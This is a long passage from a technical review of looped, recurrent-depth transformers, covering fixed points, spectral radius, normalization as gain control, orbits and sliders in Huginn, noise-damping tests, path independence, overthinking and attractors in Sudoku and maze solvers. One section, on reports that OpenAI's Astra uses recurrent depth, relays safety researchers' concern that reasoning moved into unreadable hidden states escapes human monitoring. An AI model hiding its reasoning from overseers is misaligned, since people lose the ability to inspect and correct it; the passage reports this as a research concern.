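Each figure is the best of at least a dozen settings, chosen on these same hard problems, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. Injection made the largest difference, and outer normalization mattered most on Sudoku. The ordinary transformer did about as well at chess as the best looped model, but it had at least twelve times as many parameters as most of the looped models. The chess results therefore provide little evidence about looping in particular.

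On prefix sums, a loop without injection solved 95% of new 32-bit strings but scored zero on 512-bit strings. Labovich explains that the set of fixed points depends on the number of tokens, so the basins a model learned for 32 bits don't help with 512. Chess boards and Sudoku grids stay the same size, and on those tasks the loops without injection could carry over some of what they had learned.

The spectral radius of A mattered a great deal in models without outer normalization. Among those with external recall, no run with a radius above 1.1 solved any hard problem. Outer normalization removed this limit. In one Sudoku configuration, A had a spectral radius of 3.90, but the Jacobian of the whole loop had a radius of 0.96 at the fixed points the loop reached. When Labovich left the final normalization out of the same calculation, the radius rose to 39.1. A radius below 1 is expected at these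 points because a loop hardly ever converges to an unstable fixed point, but the comparison shows that normalization kept the radius below 1.

Settling and accuracy were only loosely related. The most accurate configuration in this check solved 37% of the hard Sudokus, and its state converged for two of five inputs. Another converged for four of five but solved no hard Sudokus. Labovich treats stability as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. Five inputs per configuration are too few to confirm even that it is necessary.

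### Normalization as gain control

Normalization can help a loop settle even when it is applied only to the copies of the state that attention and the feed-forward network take as input. LayerNorm, a common form, subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) give the same output. Adding 1 to the last entry changes that output much more for the first vector than for the second. When a state's entries are ten times as spread out, its normalized copy is a tenth as sensitive to a small change in the state.

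Buehlmaier analyzes a loop of the Parcae type, h' = ρ·h + f(h, e), where ρ is a single number between 0 and 1, called the carry, and f is everything the layers add. At a fixed point, f(h*, e) = (1 − ρ)·h*. Since f takes only normalized vectors as input, its size is limited, so a larger carry means a larger settled state. An update of size 2 supports a state of size 4 at ρ = 0.5 and of size 20 at ρ = 0.9. The larger state makes the layers less sensitive, much as an automatic volume control reduces amplification when the signal gets louder.

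In one random-weight model with 32 coordinates per token, f amplified a small change by a factor of at most 1.23 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.24 at ρ = 0.9, or roughly 2.5·(1 − ρ). Adding the carry gives an upper bound on the amplification of the whole loop, ρ + 2.5·(1 − ρ), which is 1.75 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.15 at ρ = 0.9. This bound is above 1 for every ρ below 1, so it does not guarantee that the loop is a contraction.

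The mechanism can greatly amplify small changes when a token's vector becomes too uniform. When Buehlmaier shrank the state and the input until the spread of one token's vector was 0.004, f amplified small changes by a factor of up to about 980. With the weights fixed, every disturbed state still returned to its original fixed point, but such amplification could make the gradients explode during training.

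Outer normalization has a similar effect. In *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, Tomihari and Karakida (2025) study a loop that adds the attention output and the input to the state, then normalizes the sum. They prove an upper limit on how much one pass through the loop can amplify a small change, which is inversely proportional to the length of the shortest vector entering the normalization. They also find that normalization suppresses the complex eigenvalues of the Jacobian, which make a state oscillate.

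More damping is not always better. In Tomihari and Karakida's best-performing models, small differences between states neither grew nor shrank much on average over the loops, which put these models near the boundary between convergence and instability. Bai and colleagues similarly found that deep equilibrium models became harder to solve as training made them more accurate.

### Growth before decay

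The gain-control bound does not explain why Buehlmaier's loops converge. Even the exact one-step amplification, which is smaller than the bound, was above 1 at every fixed point in the models with a single carry, while the spectral radius was below 1 at the same points.

The operator norm of the Jacobian is the largest factor by which one step can lengthen a vector. It can exceed the spectral radius only if the Jacobian is non-normal. A matrix J is normal if J·Jᵀ = Jᵀ·J. Its eigenvectors are then perpendicular, and its operator norm equals its spectral radius. In a non-normal matrix, the eigenvectors may be nearly parallel or too few to describe every direction, and the operator norm can be much larger than the spectral radius.

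Buehlmaier's example is the matrix

J = [ 0.9  5 ; 0  0.9 ]

whose rows are (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9). Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so every disturbance eventually dies out. But a disturbance of (0, 1) becomes (5, 0.9) after one loop, (9, 0.81) after two and (12.15, 0.73) after three. It reaches a length of about 19 after nine loops and takes 55 loops to become smaller than it was at the start. A researcher who ran this loop eight times would see only growth and might call it unstable.

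The measured Jacobians were less extreme. Averaged over the random initializations that settled, the operator norm was 1.88 and the spectral radius 0.84 at ρ = 0.3, compared with 1.07 and 0.97 at ρ = 0.9. A larger carry therefore reduces the temporary growth but makes the loop settle more slowly.

One slow coordinate is enough to slow the whole loop. When 31 coordinates had a carry of 0.5 and the last had 0.99, the loop needed 1,535 iterations to settle to a very strict tolerance, compared with 168 when all 32 had 0.5. Wider models were also slower. At ρ = 0.9, the average gap between the spectral radius and 1 fell from 0.021 with 32 coordinates to 0.006 with 256. With the smaller gap, the slowest part of a disturbance would keep more than 80% of its size after 32 loops.

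Reducing the carry would speed up settling, but it can make training harder. Buehlmaier trained small models to copy a symbol across several positions, with attention limited to neighbouring tokens so that the symbol needed several loops to arrive. With the number of loops fixed at eight, models learned the task whether the carry was 0.5, 0.02 or 0. When the number of loops varied from 7 to 16 during training, models with a carry of 0.5 still learned the task, but those with 0.02 or 0 stayed at chance. Only a few runs tested the varied setting, so it is unclear whether models with a small carry cannot represent a solution or fail to find one.

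### Why a stable A does not certify the loop

A spectral radius below 1 for A is neither sufficient nor necessary for a stable fixed point, because the full Jacobian is A plus the derivative of R. In one dimension, a factor of 0.5 from A and a slope of 0.8 from R add up to 1.3, so the fixed point is unstable. With a factor of 1.2 and a slope of −0.5, the sum is 0.7 and the fixed point is stable.

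The constraint on A still guarantees that a fixed point exists if R is bounded and the loop's map is continuous, but not that the loop will reach it. If A is diagonal with spectral radius ρ < 1 and normalization keeps the length of R below M, each loop produces a state no longer than ρ times the old length plus M. A state that starts within M / (1 − ρ) of zero therefore stays within that distance. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from this region into itself must have a fixed point.

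For example, the loop h' = 0.5·h + R(h), where R(h) is −2·h capped to the range from −3 to 3, keeps the state bounded and has a fixed point at 0. But near 0, each pass multiplies the state by 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so small disturbances grow while alternating in sign. The cap eventually stops the growth, and the state ends up alternating between 2 and −2.

Something like this seems to happen in untrained transformers. In Buehlmaier's tests, the state was still moving around a bounded region after 20,000 iterations in one or two of every ten random initializations, although their carry was below 1. With 256 coordinates and ρ = 0.9, this happened in 29 of 100. These models are tiny and simplify Parcae in several ways, so the percentages may not apply to large trained models. In one model that Buehlmaier trained, the spectral radius at the settled state fell from 0.84 before training to 0.72 after,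 so training doesn't always push a loop towards instability.

### Untrained models and a controlled sweep

Blayney and colleagues separated the effects of design from those of learning by looping untrained 12-layer blocks. They tested the normalization schemes of Huginn, Ouro and the retrofitted models, each with and without input injection, using five random initializations for each combination. Every scheme was unstable without injection, and adding it made most settle, though Ouro's remained unstable.

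One of the unstable designs looked stable at first because the cosine similarity between loops approached 1. When a block normalizes only the copies of the state that its sublayers read and has no injection, the state keeps growing. Each update becomes small relative to the state, so its direction hardly changes, and cosine similarity measures only direction. The state still moves as far in each loop as before, so a test for convergence should also measure the distance between successive states.

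In models that don't normalize the residual stream, the spectral radius of A explains why injection works at random initialization. If the entries of a large D × D matrix are independent random numbers with standard deviation σ, its spectral radius is close to σ·√D. Xavier initialization, a standard recipe for starting weights, gives the projection of h and e a σ of √(2 / (3D)), so the half that acts on h has a spectral radius of about 0.82 for any large D. An untrained model with this kind of injection therefore starts with a stable A, while one without injection starts with the identity. This explanation covers only the linear part, and some of the injected models oscillated when they had 16 layers instead of 12.

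Trained models had even smaller values. Blayney and colleagues measured a spectral radius for A of 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama, 0.45 in a retrofitted TinyLlama and 0.52 in a retrofitted OLMo-2. They also reported 0.24 for Huginn, but noted that Huginn normalizes the residual stream itself, so the linear-plus-remainder form does not hold for it. The 0.24 therefore describes one matrix in Huginn and doesn't measure the stability of its loop.

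To test whether A causes the difference in behaviour, Blayney and colleagues trained versions of the 140-million-parameter Parcae model in which a single number ρ, set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.0, replaced the matrix A. They also trained a version with Parcae's usual learned A. They trained with eight loops on average and at most 16, and tested with up to 128.

With ρ = 1.0, the state kept growing, and perplexity rose once the model ran for more loops than in training. In the stable versions, state size and perplexity stayed steady. The spread of each layer's attention stayed close to its loop 16 value at ρ = 0.25 but drifted at ρ = 1.0. Since these models differ only in ρ, this is the most direct evidence that A determines whether a model tolerates extra loops. However, the sweep has no fixed value between 0.75 and 1.0, so it can't show how close to 1 the carry can safely get.

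Steady perplexity also means that the extra loops brought no improvement. Prairie and colleagues likewise found that the gains of Parcae models with up to 1.3 billion parameters levelled off near the average number of loops used in training. The loss approached its floor exponentially, as one would expect if each loop removed a constant share of the remaining distance to a fixed point. Buehlmaier offers this explanation only as a hypothesis. According to the fitted curve, a model trained with an average of 12 loops needs three times as many loops to get equally close to its floor as one trained with an average of four.

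## Convergence, orbits and drift in trained language models

Two papers from 2019 reported different results on whether the states of a weight-tied transformer converge. Bai, Kolter and Koltun based deep equilibrium models on the observation that the states changed less with each further layer. Lan and colleagues measured the distance and angle between each layer's input and output in ALBERT, a language model that applies a single layer up to 24 times. The changes were smaller than in BERT, an ordinary transformer of similar design, but they did not shrink to zero within 24 layers. Lan and colleagues described the states as oscillating rather than converging.

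Both observations can be right. ALBERT has no input injection, while deep equilibrium models do. Also, 24 applications may be too few to tell slow convergence from drift, as in the worked example with a = 0.99. Settling the question for a trained model requires running it for many more loops and checking what kind of motion remains.

### Huginn's three kinds of trajectory

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn only to predict the next token after a random number of loops, starting from fresh random noise each time. The training loss has no term that rewards reaching a fixed point. To choose the number of loops, they drew a value from a normal distribution with mean log(32) − 1/8 and standard deviation 1/2, exponentiated it, drew from a Poisson distribution with that mean, and added 1. Half of the loop counts are below about 29, and roughly 3% are above 75. Gradients flow back through only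 the last eight loops.

This training procedure probably favours states that settle, because the coda has to decode states from very different depths with the same weights. A state that has stopped moving and no longer depends on its starting noise is easy to decode at any depth. But a state that keeps moving in directions the coda ignores would be just as easy to decode, so we can't tell from the training procedure alone which to expect.

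Geiping and colleagues ran the trained model for 128 loops, took the last state as an approximate limit, and plotted the distance of each token's state from it at every loop. Tokens converged at very different speeds. In one harmful request, the states converged especially slowly around the words "really wrong". The three dots of an ellipsis were identical tokens but behaved differently from one another, presumably because attention gave each of them a different context. The distance for the token "school" went up and down instead of falling steadily.

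Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Plotting the first six in pairs gives three flat pictures of a single token's path through 5,280 dimensions. Many tokens moved to a point and stayed there. The "3" in a math problem that begins with Claire making a 3 egg omelette went into an orbit, visible in all three pictures. The token "wrong" was a slider, meaning it kept moving in one direction.

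Geiping and colleagues suggest that the model could use orbits for arithmetic, since other researchers have found periodic patterns in ordinary transformers trained on arithmetic. They also suggest that the model could use a slider to count loops. Both suggestions are guesses based on the shape of the paths. The orbits also appeared on words such as "makes" and "thinks", which have no obvious connection to arithmetic.

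When the model started from different noise, the same token followed the same kind of path. Geiping and colleagues call this path independence, though in its stricter sense the term means reaching the same final state. Two runs can follow the same orbit and still be at different points on it after 128 loops.

A path that looks like an orbit may be a slow spiral into a fixed point. Suppose each loop rotates the state's displacement from a fixed point by 60 degrees and multiplies its length by ρ. With ρ = 1, the state repeats every six loops. With ρ = 0.999, it converges, but after 128 loops the displacement still has 88% of its original length. The two would be hard to tell apart in a plot. The Jacobian's eigenvalues at the centre of the path would help distinguish them, but the plots don't include them.

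Convergence speed also varied with the subject of the text. In a separate test, Geiping and colleagues stopped the loop once the output probabilities barely changed from one loop to the next. Questions about moral scenarios took on average 3.5 more loops than questions about high school mathematics. Starting each token from the previous token's last state, instead of from noise, saved one or two loops. Both results concern the output probabilities, which can settle before the state does.

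### Three models settle and Ouro drifts

Blayney and colleagues compared designs by running Huginn, the retrofitted Llama, the 770-million-parameter Parcae and the smaller Ouro on 256 grade-school math problems from the standard GSM8K benchmark. For each layer in the loop, they measured the distance between its output at every loop and its output at loop 128. Huginn, Llama and Parcae came close to their final states within a few loops, but Ouro kept drifting.

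In the three models that settled, different layers had different resting states, so the core repeated one closed path through them, the cyclic fixed point described earlier. The proof that a settled model must follow such a path also covers loops with input injection, because the injected input e is the same in every loop.

If the state settles across loops, attention must settle too. Blayney and colleagues prove that if a layer's input moves by a distance d between two loops, its attention weights move by at most a constant times d. The constant depends on the size of the layer's query and key matrices and on an upper limit for its input, which normalization provides. In the measurements, each layer's attention pattern was most similar to its own pattern in other loops, even in Ouro over the first eight loops.

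The distance to the state at loop 128 is zero at loop 128 for any trajectory, so a fall to zero does not by itself show convergence. In the worked example that drifts by 3 per loop, the distance falls in a straight line from 384 to 0. In the example with a = 0.5, it falls below 1% of its starting value after seven loops and stays there. The evidence for convergence is therefore that the distance drops early and stays small, as it did in three of the models.

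Ouro's steps from one loop to the next also became small, even though its state did not settle. This is possible because shrinking steps can still add up without limit. For example, a state that moves by 3/t at loop t (3, 1.5, 1, 0.75 and so on) moves by only 0.02 at loop 128, but by then it has travelled 16.3 in total. Ouro normalizes its state after every loop, so the state can't grow without limit, but steps of these sizes around a circle would keep a state circling forever. Ouro may also be converging very slowly, over many more than 128 loops, which the measurements don't rule out.

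Most of this drift occurs far beyond the four to eight loops used to train Ouro. It isn't clearly a defect, since a loop without input injection would lose the information in its input if it converged to the same fixed point for every text.

### How a program labels a trajectory

The plots of orbits and sliders came from a few hand-picked tokens. To find out how common they are, Blayney and colleagues wrote a program that labels every token in the GSM8K test set. It takes the state after the last layer of the core at each of 128 loops and computes its cosine similarity to the state at loop 128. This gives 127 values, and the program assigns the first label that fits:

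1. Fixed point, if at least 90% of the values are 0.95 or higher.
2. Orbit, if the values oscillate around their straight-line trend with a peak-to-peak height of at least 0.05 and complete at least two cycles.
3. Slider, if the straight-line trend rises by more than 0.05 over the whole series.
4. Unknown, in all other cases.

The program finds the oscillation with a Fourier transform, which splits a series into regular waves. On an orbit, the state repeatedly approaches its final position, at loop 128, and moves away again, so the similarity rises and falls. A slider's state gets steadily closer to that position, so the similarity keeps rising.

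The threshold for a fixed point, a cosine similarity of 0.95, is loose because it allows an angle of about 18 degrees. A state of constant length could circle forever on a path with a diameter about 30% of that length, and the program would still label it a fixed point. It would also give that label to a slow drift through the same angle.

The program can also make the opposite error. Suppose a token's similarity starts at 0.5 and its gap to 1 shrinks by about a tenth with every loop. The similarity reaches 0.95 at about loop 23, too late to meet the 90% requirement, and the straight-line trend then rises by about 0.2. The program therefore labels the token a slider, even though it has practically converged by the middle of the run. Some of the few sliders in the counts may be slowly converging tokens like this one.

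The labels for individual layers suggest the same problem. When Blayney and colleagues applied the program to every layer in the core, it often labelled the same token an orbit at one layer and a fixed point at another. If the states of all tokens were constant at one layer, the outputs of every later layer would be constant too. The most likely explanation is that the same oscillation is slightly larger at some layers than at others and crosses the threshold only at those layers.

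### How rare the orbits are

By this count, nearly all of Huginn's tokens reach a fixed point. The exceptions depend on the system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's question.

| Text before the math problem | Huginn's tokens without a fixed point | Problems with at least one such token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 0.76% |
| Short instruction about mathematics | 0.01% | 0.45% |
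| Long description of a thoughtful assistant | 0.14% | 2.81% |
| Padding tokens, as many as in the long description | 0.05% | 0.83% |

Geiping and colleagues used the long description as the prompt for their well-known plots of orbits. Exceptions were seven times as common with this prompt as with no prompt, and nearly all were orbits. Padding of the same length had a smaller effect, so the prompt's wording seems to matter as well as its length. The plots therefore show real behaviour, but under the condition that produced it most often.

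In the retrofitted Llama, the share of tokens without a fixed point rounded to 0.00% under all four conditions. With no prompt, one of the 1,319 problems (0.08%) contained an orbit.

Blayney and colleagues warn that the exact percentages vary significantly with the thresholds, which they chose by looking at trajectories until the labels matched their intuition. Across the settings they tried, exceptions stayed rare and the long prompt always produced more of them, so these two findings are more reliable than the figure of 0.02%.

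In a stricter test, about a third of the texts that Huang and colleagues studied never met the convergence criterion, even after 1,024 loops. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the models differ and a single token can keep a whole text from passing. Still, "99.98% of tokens converge" means that those tokens stay within 18 degrees of their last state for most of the run, and they may still be moving.

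The rates also don't measure how important orbits are. A model could use orbits for only a few decisive tokens, such as the numbers in a math problem, and they would still affect the answer. Blayney and colleagues examined the problem where Huginn's largest orbit occurred and found that most measures of attention stayed the same from loop to loop, which makes it less likely that this orbit had a large effect on the computation.

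### What happens to a disturbance

Another way to test for a fixed point is to disturb the state and see whether the disturbance dies out. In *Beyond Depth Truncation*, Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026) added random noise with a norm 10% of the state's partway through the computation, then tracked the difference between the disturbed and undisturbed runs. If the ratio of the difference's size from one step to the next is below 1, the difference shrinks on average with each further application of the block, or each further layer in an ordinary transformer.

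| Model | Type | Noise ratio per step |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn | looped, 32 loops | 0.892 |
| Sona | looped, 8 block applications | 1.067 |
| Sona after 1,000 more steps, fixed depth | looped, 8 block applications | 1.069 |
| Sona after 1,000 more steps, random depth | looped, up to 8 block applications | 1.053 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | ordinary, 28 layers | 1.011 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ordinary, 28 layers | 1.060 |

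A disturbance in Huginn shrinks by a factor of 0.892 per loop, so it halves about every six loops and falls below 3% of its original size after 32. In Sona, the group's own 543-million-parameter model, a disturbance grows by about two thirds over eight applications.

The undisturbed runs are consistent with this. Huginn's step size, relative to the length of the state, fell from 0.92 to 0.019 over 32 loops, an average factor of about 0.88 per loop. This is close to the 0.892 from the noise test. The two factors should be similar near a stable fixed point, because the same Jacobian shrinks both steps and disturbances. Sona's relative step sizes were 0.26, 0.35, 0.40, 0.33, 0.29, 0.39, 0.52 and 0.41, with no sign of decay.

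A state that moves by 2% of its length in one step can still be more than 2% from its limit. If each later step is 0.88 times as long as the one before and all point the same way, the remaining steps add up to about 14% of the state's length. If the steps change direction as they shrink, they partly cancel and the remaining distance is much shorter.

The noise test can't establish Dau and colleagues' conclusion that Huginn learned a contraction. A contraction must shrink every difference between states, but random noise mostly measures the average over directions. Suppose 5,279 of a state's 5,280 coordinates shrink by a factor of 0.892 per loop and the last one grows by a factor of 1.05. Random noise would shrink for about 29 loops, to roughly 7% of its original length, before the growing coordinate made it lengthen again. The fixed point would be unstable, but a test over 32 loops could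 easily miss the instability. For the same reason, a few tokens can orbit even when the average factor is 0.892.

The comparison with Sona needs care because Sona, like the Universal Transformer, doesn't apply the same map at every step, so it has no obvious fixed point. It applies two different blocks, four times each, and adds a learned signal for each iteration. Its ratio, like those of the ordinary transformers, measures how sensitive the computation is to noise.

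The per-step ratios are also rough summaries. Dau and colleagues report that noise grew more than 80-fold over the 28 layers of Qwen3, but a constant ratio of 1.06 per layer would give only about fivefold growth. The ratio must differ between layers or depend on where the noise enters.

It is unclear why Huginn damps noise. Random loop counts in training are an obvious possible cause, and the two retrained versions of Sona, which started from the same weights and used the same data, tested this directly. Random depth lowered the ratio only from 1.069 to 1.053. Dau and colleagues take this as evidence that the depth schedule is not responsible. However, the result shows only that a short period of random depth isn't enough, because Sona had already trained for 40,000 steps at a fixed depth, while Huginn had random loop counts from the beginning. They also name model size, the amount of training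 data and the design of the core as possible causes, and Huginn differs from Sona in all of these.

### Turning steps and larger jumps

Steps can get shorter while following either a straight line or a curve. Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, measured the length of each step and the angle between consecutive steps. They trained a 12-layer model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with three separate loops. Layer 4 repeats alone, then layers 5 and 6 repeat as a pair, and then layer 7 repeats alone.

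In all three loops, the steps became much smaller within five to ten iterations. The cosine between consecutive steps settled at about 0.5 to 0.65, so each step turned about 50 to 60 degrees from the one before. Pappone and colleagues describe the steps as increasingly orthogonal, but orthogonal steps would be 90 degrees apart. The path is better described as a shrinking spiral, like the rotating example with ρ below 1. In that example, changing ρ to 1 is enough to turn the spiral into an orbit, so it isn't surprising that a model whose states usually spiral inward also produces an occasional orbit.

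The state moved much further when it passed from one loop to the next. Pappone and colleagues divide the length of this jump by the average step in the previous loop, and the ratio was well above 1 throughout training. They interpret the loops as making fine adjustments and the move to new layers as making coarse ones. But part of the contrast comes from the measure. Later steps in a loop are tiny, so running the loop for longer lowers its average step and raises the ratio. Each loop also receives fresh noise, which may add to the jump.

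An early-stopping rule derived from the spiral ends the loop when the difference between two consecutive steps is small twice in a row. Raising the stopping threshold cut time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds with almost no change in perplexity, whereas a rule based on step size alone lost quality at the loosest thresholds.

Stopping when the difference between consecutive steps is small saves computation, but it does not detect convergence. In the worked example that drifts through 0, 3, 6 and 9, consecutive steps are identical, so the rule would stop almost at once even though the state never settles. On a steady orbit with a turn of 60 degrees, the difference between two consecutive steps is exactly as long as a step, so the rule does no better there than measuring step size.

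The experiment used one small model, and its averages over tokens would hide orbits as rare as Huginn's. But most looped language models have a single loop, so the experiment is one of the few sources on what happens when a model runs several loops in sequence.

### Models with few loops

In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* brought looping to wide attention by reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (2026) reports that safety researchers worried that more of the model's reasoning would take place in hidden states that nobody can read. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that the "depth of the computation graph" of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two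 of GPT-4" (quoted in the blog post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, 2026). That makes Astra at most about twice as deep as GPT-4, whose depth OpenAI has not published. The quoted statement does not establish whether Astra loops, although Kahn writes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's written reasoning legible. The blog post's guess is that Astra has three or four loops, while the machine-learning author Raschka thinks the original report may have meant another technique or misunderstood looping.

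If Astra runs only a few loops, it may never come near a fixed point, but this is an inference because no measurements of its states have been published. At Huginn's rate of 0.892 per loop, four loops would leave 63% of a disturbance. If each loop halved the disturbance, four would leave 6%. The five-loop models of Huang and colleagues got close enough to a fixed point to reuse their last stored keys and values. A model with few loops can therefore nearly settle, but only if it converges quickly. The same uncertainty applies to other recent models. An AI-written literature summary in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* lists Loopie, with 20 billion parameters, as the largest published looped model and gives its loop count as two.

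## Whether a settled state is a correct answer

A state that has stopped changing may still be the wrong answer. Three claims are easy to confuse: the state has settled, it would settle in the same place from any start, and that place is the right answer. The worked examples show that each can be true without the next. The loop h' = 2·h + 3, capped to the range from −9 to 9, always settles, but where it settles depends on the start. The loop h' = 0.5·h + 3 settles at 6 from every start, which is wrong if the right answer is 7.

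A model can also produce the right answer after a certain number of loops without its state ever settling. Starting from 0, the update h' = h + 3 reaches 24 after eight loops and 27 after nine. If the right answer is 24, training with exactly eight loops doesn't penalize this solution. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad point out that training with a fixed number of loops permits such solutions, and that they fail when a user runs extra loops.

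### Overthinking and progressive training

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this failure overthinking, in which a recurrent network's output gets worse when it runs for many more loops than in training. Their networks looped a block of four convolutional layers. Earlier networks of this kind, trained on 9 × 9 mazes, had solved mazes only up to 13 × 13.

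Their remedy combines input injection with progressive training. Progressive training first runs the network for a random number of loops, n, without tracking gradients. It then runs k more loops from the resulting state, with n + k at most 30, and trains the network to output the solution. The network has no information about how many loops came before, so it can't learn a step that works only at loop five. When the first n loops have already solved the problem, this training also rewards leaving the solution unchanged.

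With both changes, networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved 59 × 59 and 201 × 201 mazes. *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that, without injection, a looped transformer trained on linear regression diverged soon after it passed the number of loops used in training.

### Path independence and its test

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, proposed that models make good use of extra loops when they are path independent. They call a model path independent if it ends in the same state, or the same cycle of states, from any start. For example, the loop h' = ReLU(−5·h + 3) ends up alternating between 0 and 3 from almost every start.

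One test of path independence runs a model on two inputs until it reaches a final state for each. It then swaps the two states, so that each input starts from the other's final state, and runs the model again. The score is the average cosine similarity between the first and second final states for the same input, and a path-independent model scores 1. A model might pass this test and still fail from some unusual start, so a second test searches for starts that make it fail. On 13 × 13 mazes, this search lowered one network's score from 0.32 to 0.09 and its accuracy from 87% to zero. Another network kept a score of 1.00 and an accuracy of 100%.

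Among many small networks, those with higher path-independence scores were more accurate on hard problems, provided that they ran for enough loops. To test whether path independence causes the higher accuracy, Anil and colleagues retrained twelve networks on prefix sums. Starting half of the examples from random noise, or varying the number of loops, raised both the score and the accuracy. Penalizing agreement between different starts lowered both. These results support a causal link, although random starts could also help in other ways. In other experiments, such scores did not predict which trained copies of a model would generalize.

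A network can give a correct answer without reaching a settled state. One maze network scored 0.99 for path independence and solved 99.98% of mazes, but its state ended in a cycle. The decoded route must have stayed the same while the state kept changing.

### Wrong fixed points in puzzle solvers

Small puzzle-solving models are the clearest examples of models that settle on a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in 2025. It has 27 million parameters and two recurrent modules that update at different rates. Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces the two modules with a single network of about 7 million parameters, which alternates between refining a scratch state and refining its current answer. Both models decode an answer after each round of updates, called a segment. HRM's training sends gradients back through only one segment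 at a time. Wang and colleagues justified this shortcut by assuming that the state stays fixed once the model has found the answer.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, checked this assumption on Sudoku-Extreme, a benchmark with 1,000 very hard training puzzles and more than 420,000 test puzzles. HRM solves 55% of the test puzzles, and once it finds a solution, it keeps it. But on very easy puzzles, which Ren and Liu made by blanking out one row or one cell of a complete grid, HRM held a stable answer only about 75% of the time. It sometimes failed throughout on a puzzle with a single empty cell. They attribute this to training on hard puzzles only, which includes few examples of keeping a nearly finished grid unchanged. Adding an easier copy of each training puzzle removed the failures and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles to 59.9%.

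HRM also settles on wrong answers. For one puzzle, Ren and Liu started the model from many points on a plane through its state space and found two attractors, one correct and one wrong. The state consistently moved to the nearer one. Along the straight line from the wrong attractor to the correct one, the number of broken Sudoku rules rose slightly and then fell to zero. The wrong attractor therefore resembles a local minimum of rule violations, although Ren and Liu consider it premature to conclude that HRM minimizes them.

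On some puzzles, HRM's state stayed near a wrong "fixed point" for many segments before jumping to the solution. This can't be a stable fixed point in the strict sense, because HRM is deterministic and a state converging to a stable fixed point never leaves. It must be a slow point or a saddle. This matters because extra loops can move a state past a slow point but not out of a stable wrong answer.

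Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses rather than reasons, partly because its error on a single puzzle stays flat for many segments and then drops to zero almost at once. This is weak evidence, because the state could be making progress that the decoded grid doesn't yet show. The benefit of repeated attempts is better evidence. Voting over versions of a puzzle with relabelled digits raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%, and voting over ten checkpoints from the same training run raised it to 64.2%. Together with the easier training puzzles, these methods reached 96.9%. But relabelling changes the input and each checkpoint has different weights, so every attempt uses a different loop map. The gains show that a slightly different map often leads to the solution, but they don't show that the original map would reach it from another starting state.

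### Training solutions to be attractors

Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, tried to make correct solutions easier to reach from many starts. By an attractor they mean a fixed point, a small region or a cycle that draws in nearby states. They took a TRM-style model, started each training run from random noise and added a little more noise at every update:

h' = h + 0.95·(F(h, e) − h) + 0.01·ε

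where ε is a fresh random vector. The random starts train the model to find the solution from many places, and the added noise is meant to keep it from getting stuck in wrong attractors. The table shows accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme and on mazes with a single shortest path.

| Model and computation | Sudoku | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| TRM-style model, 16 iterations | 84.8% | 44.9% |
| With random starts | 86.0% | 68.6% |
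| With random starts and noise | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| Same model, 64 iterations | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| 64 iterations from each of 128 starts | 99.8% | 93.0% |

The new training nearly doubled accuracy on mazes but added only 1.6 points on Sudoku, where most of the improvement came from extra computation at test time. The result in the last row used 8,192 iterations per puzzle, and each Sudoku iteration is 42 layers deep. An ordinary network of 42 separate blocks solved 2.6% of the Sudokus, though it had learned 94% of its training puzzles.

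When the program runs the model from many starting states, it has to choose one answer, and one method is to pick the run whose state moved least in its last few iterations. After the new training, this method did at least as well as a majority vote. In the original TRM-style model it could do worse, because some of the most settled states gave wrong answers. Huang, Geng and Kolter therefore treat convergence as a learned proxy for correctness, not as proof of it. The proxy's reliability matters most for problems whose answers are hard to check, unlike Sudoku, where a program can check a finished grid against the rules.

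They also use attractors to predict which kind of extra computation will help. If no attractor is correct, neither more loops nor more starts will solve the problem. If correct and wrong attractors coexist, new starts help most, because more loops only bring the state closer to the attractor it is already approaching.

### When later loops overwrite a solution

Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, found overthinking in a TRM that uses attention. Its accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme peaked at 62.2% after 468 layers and fell to 58.1% after 1,872. Right after the model solved a puzzle, its state nearly settled, moving by 3% of its length per update. The movement then grew again to 10%, and 36 updates after first solving the puzzles, the model no longer had the right answer for 19.7% of them.

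The state was also sensitive to small changes. A disturbance of one ten-thousandth of the state's length roughly doubled with each update and grew to about the size of the state within 12 updates. This TRM could therefore decode the same correct grid for many updates without being near a stable fixed point.

Their alternative, InfiLoop, changes how much of each new state the model accepts. If z is the block's latest output, the next state is

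h' = h + γ·(z − h), with γ = w / (β·D + w)

where w is a positive weight that the model computes from z, D is a running total of earlier weights, and β is a learned factor below 1 that discounts old ones. When all outputs get the same weight, γ approaches 1 − β, which was 0.56 after training. In practice γ averaged about 0.40 while the model searched, jumped to 0.91 when it completed the puzzle and then returned to 0.56.

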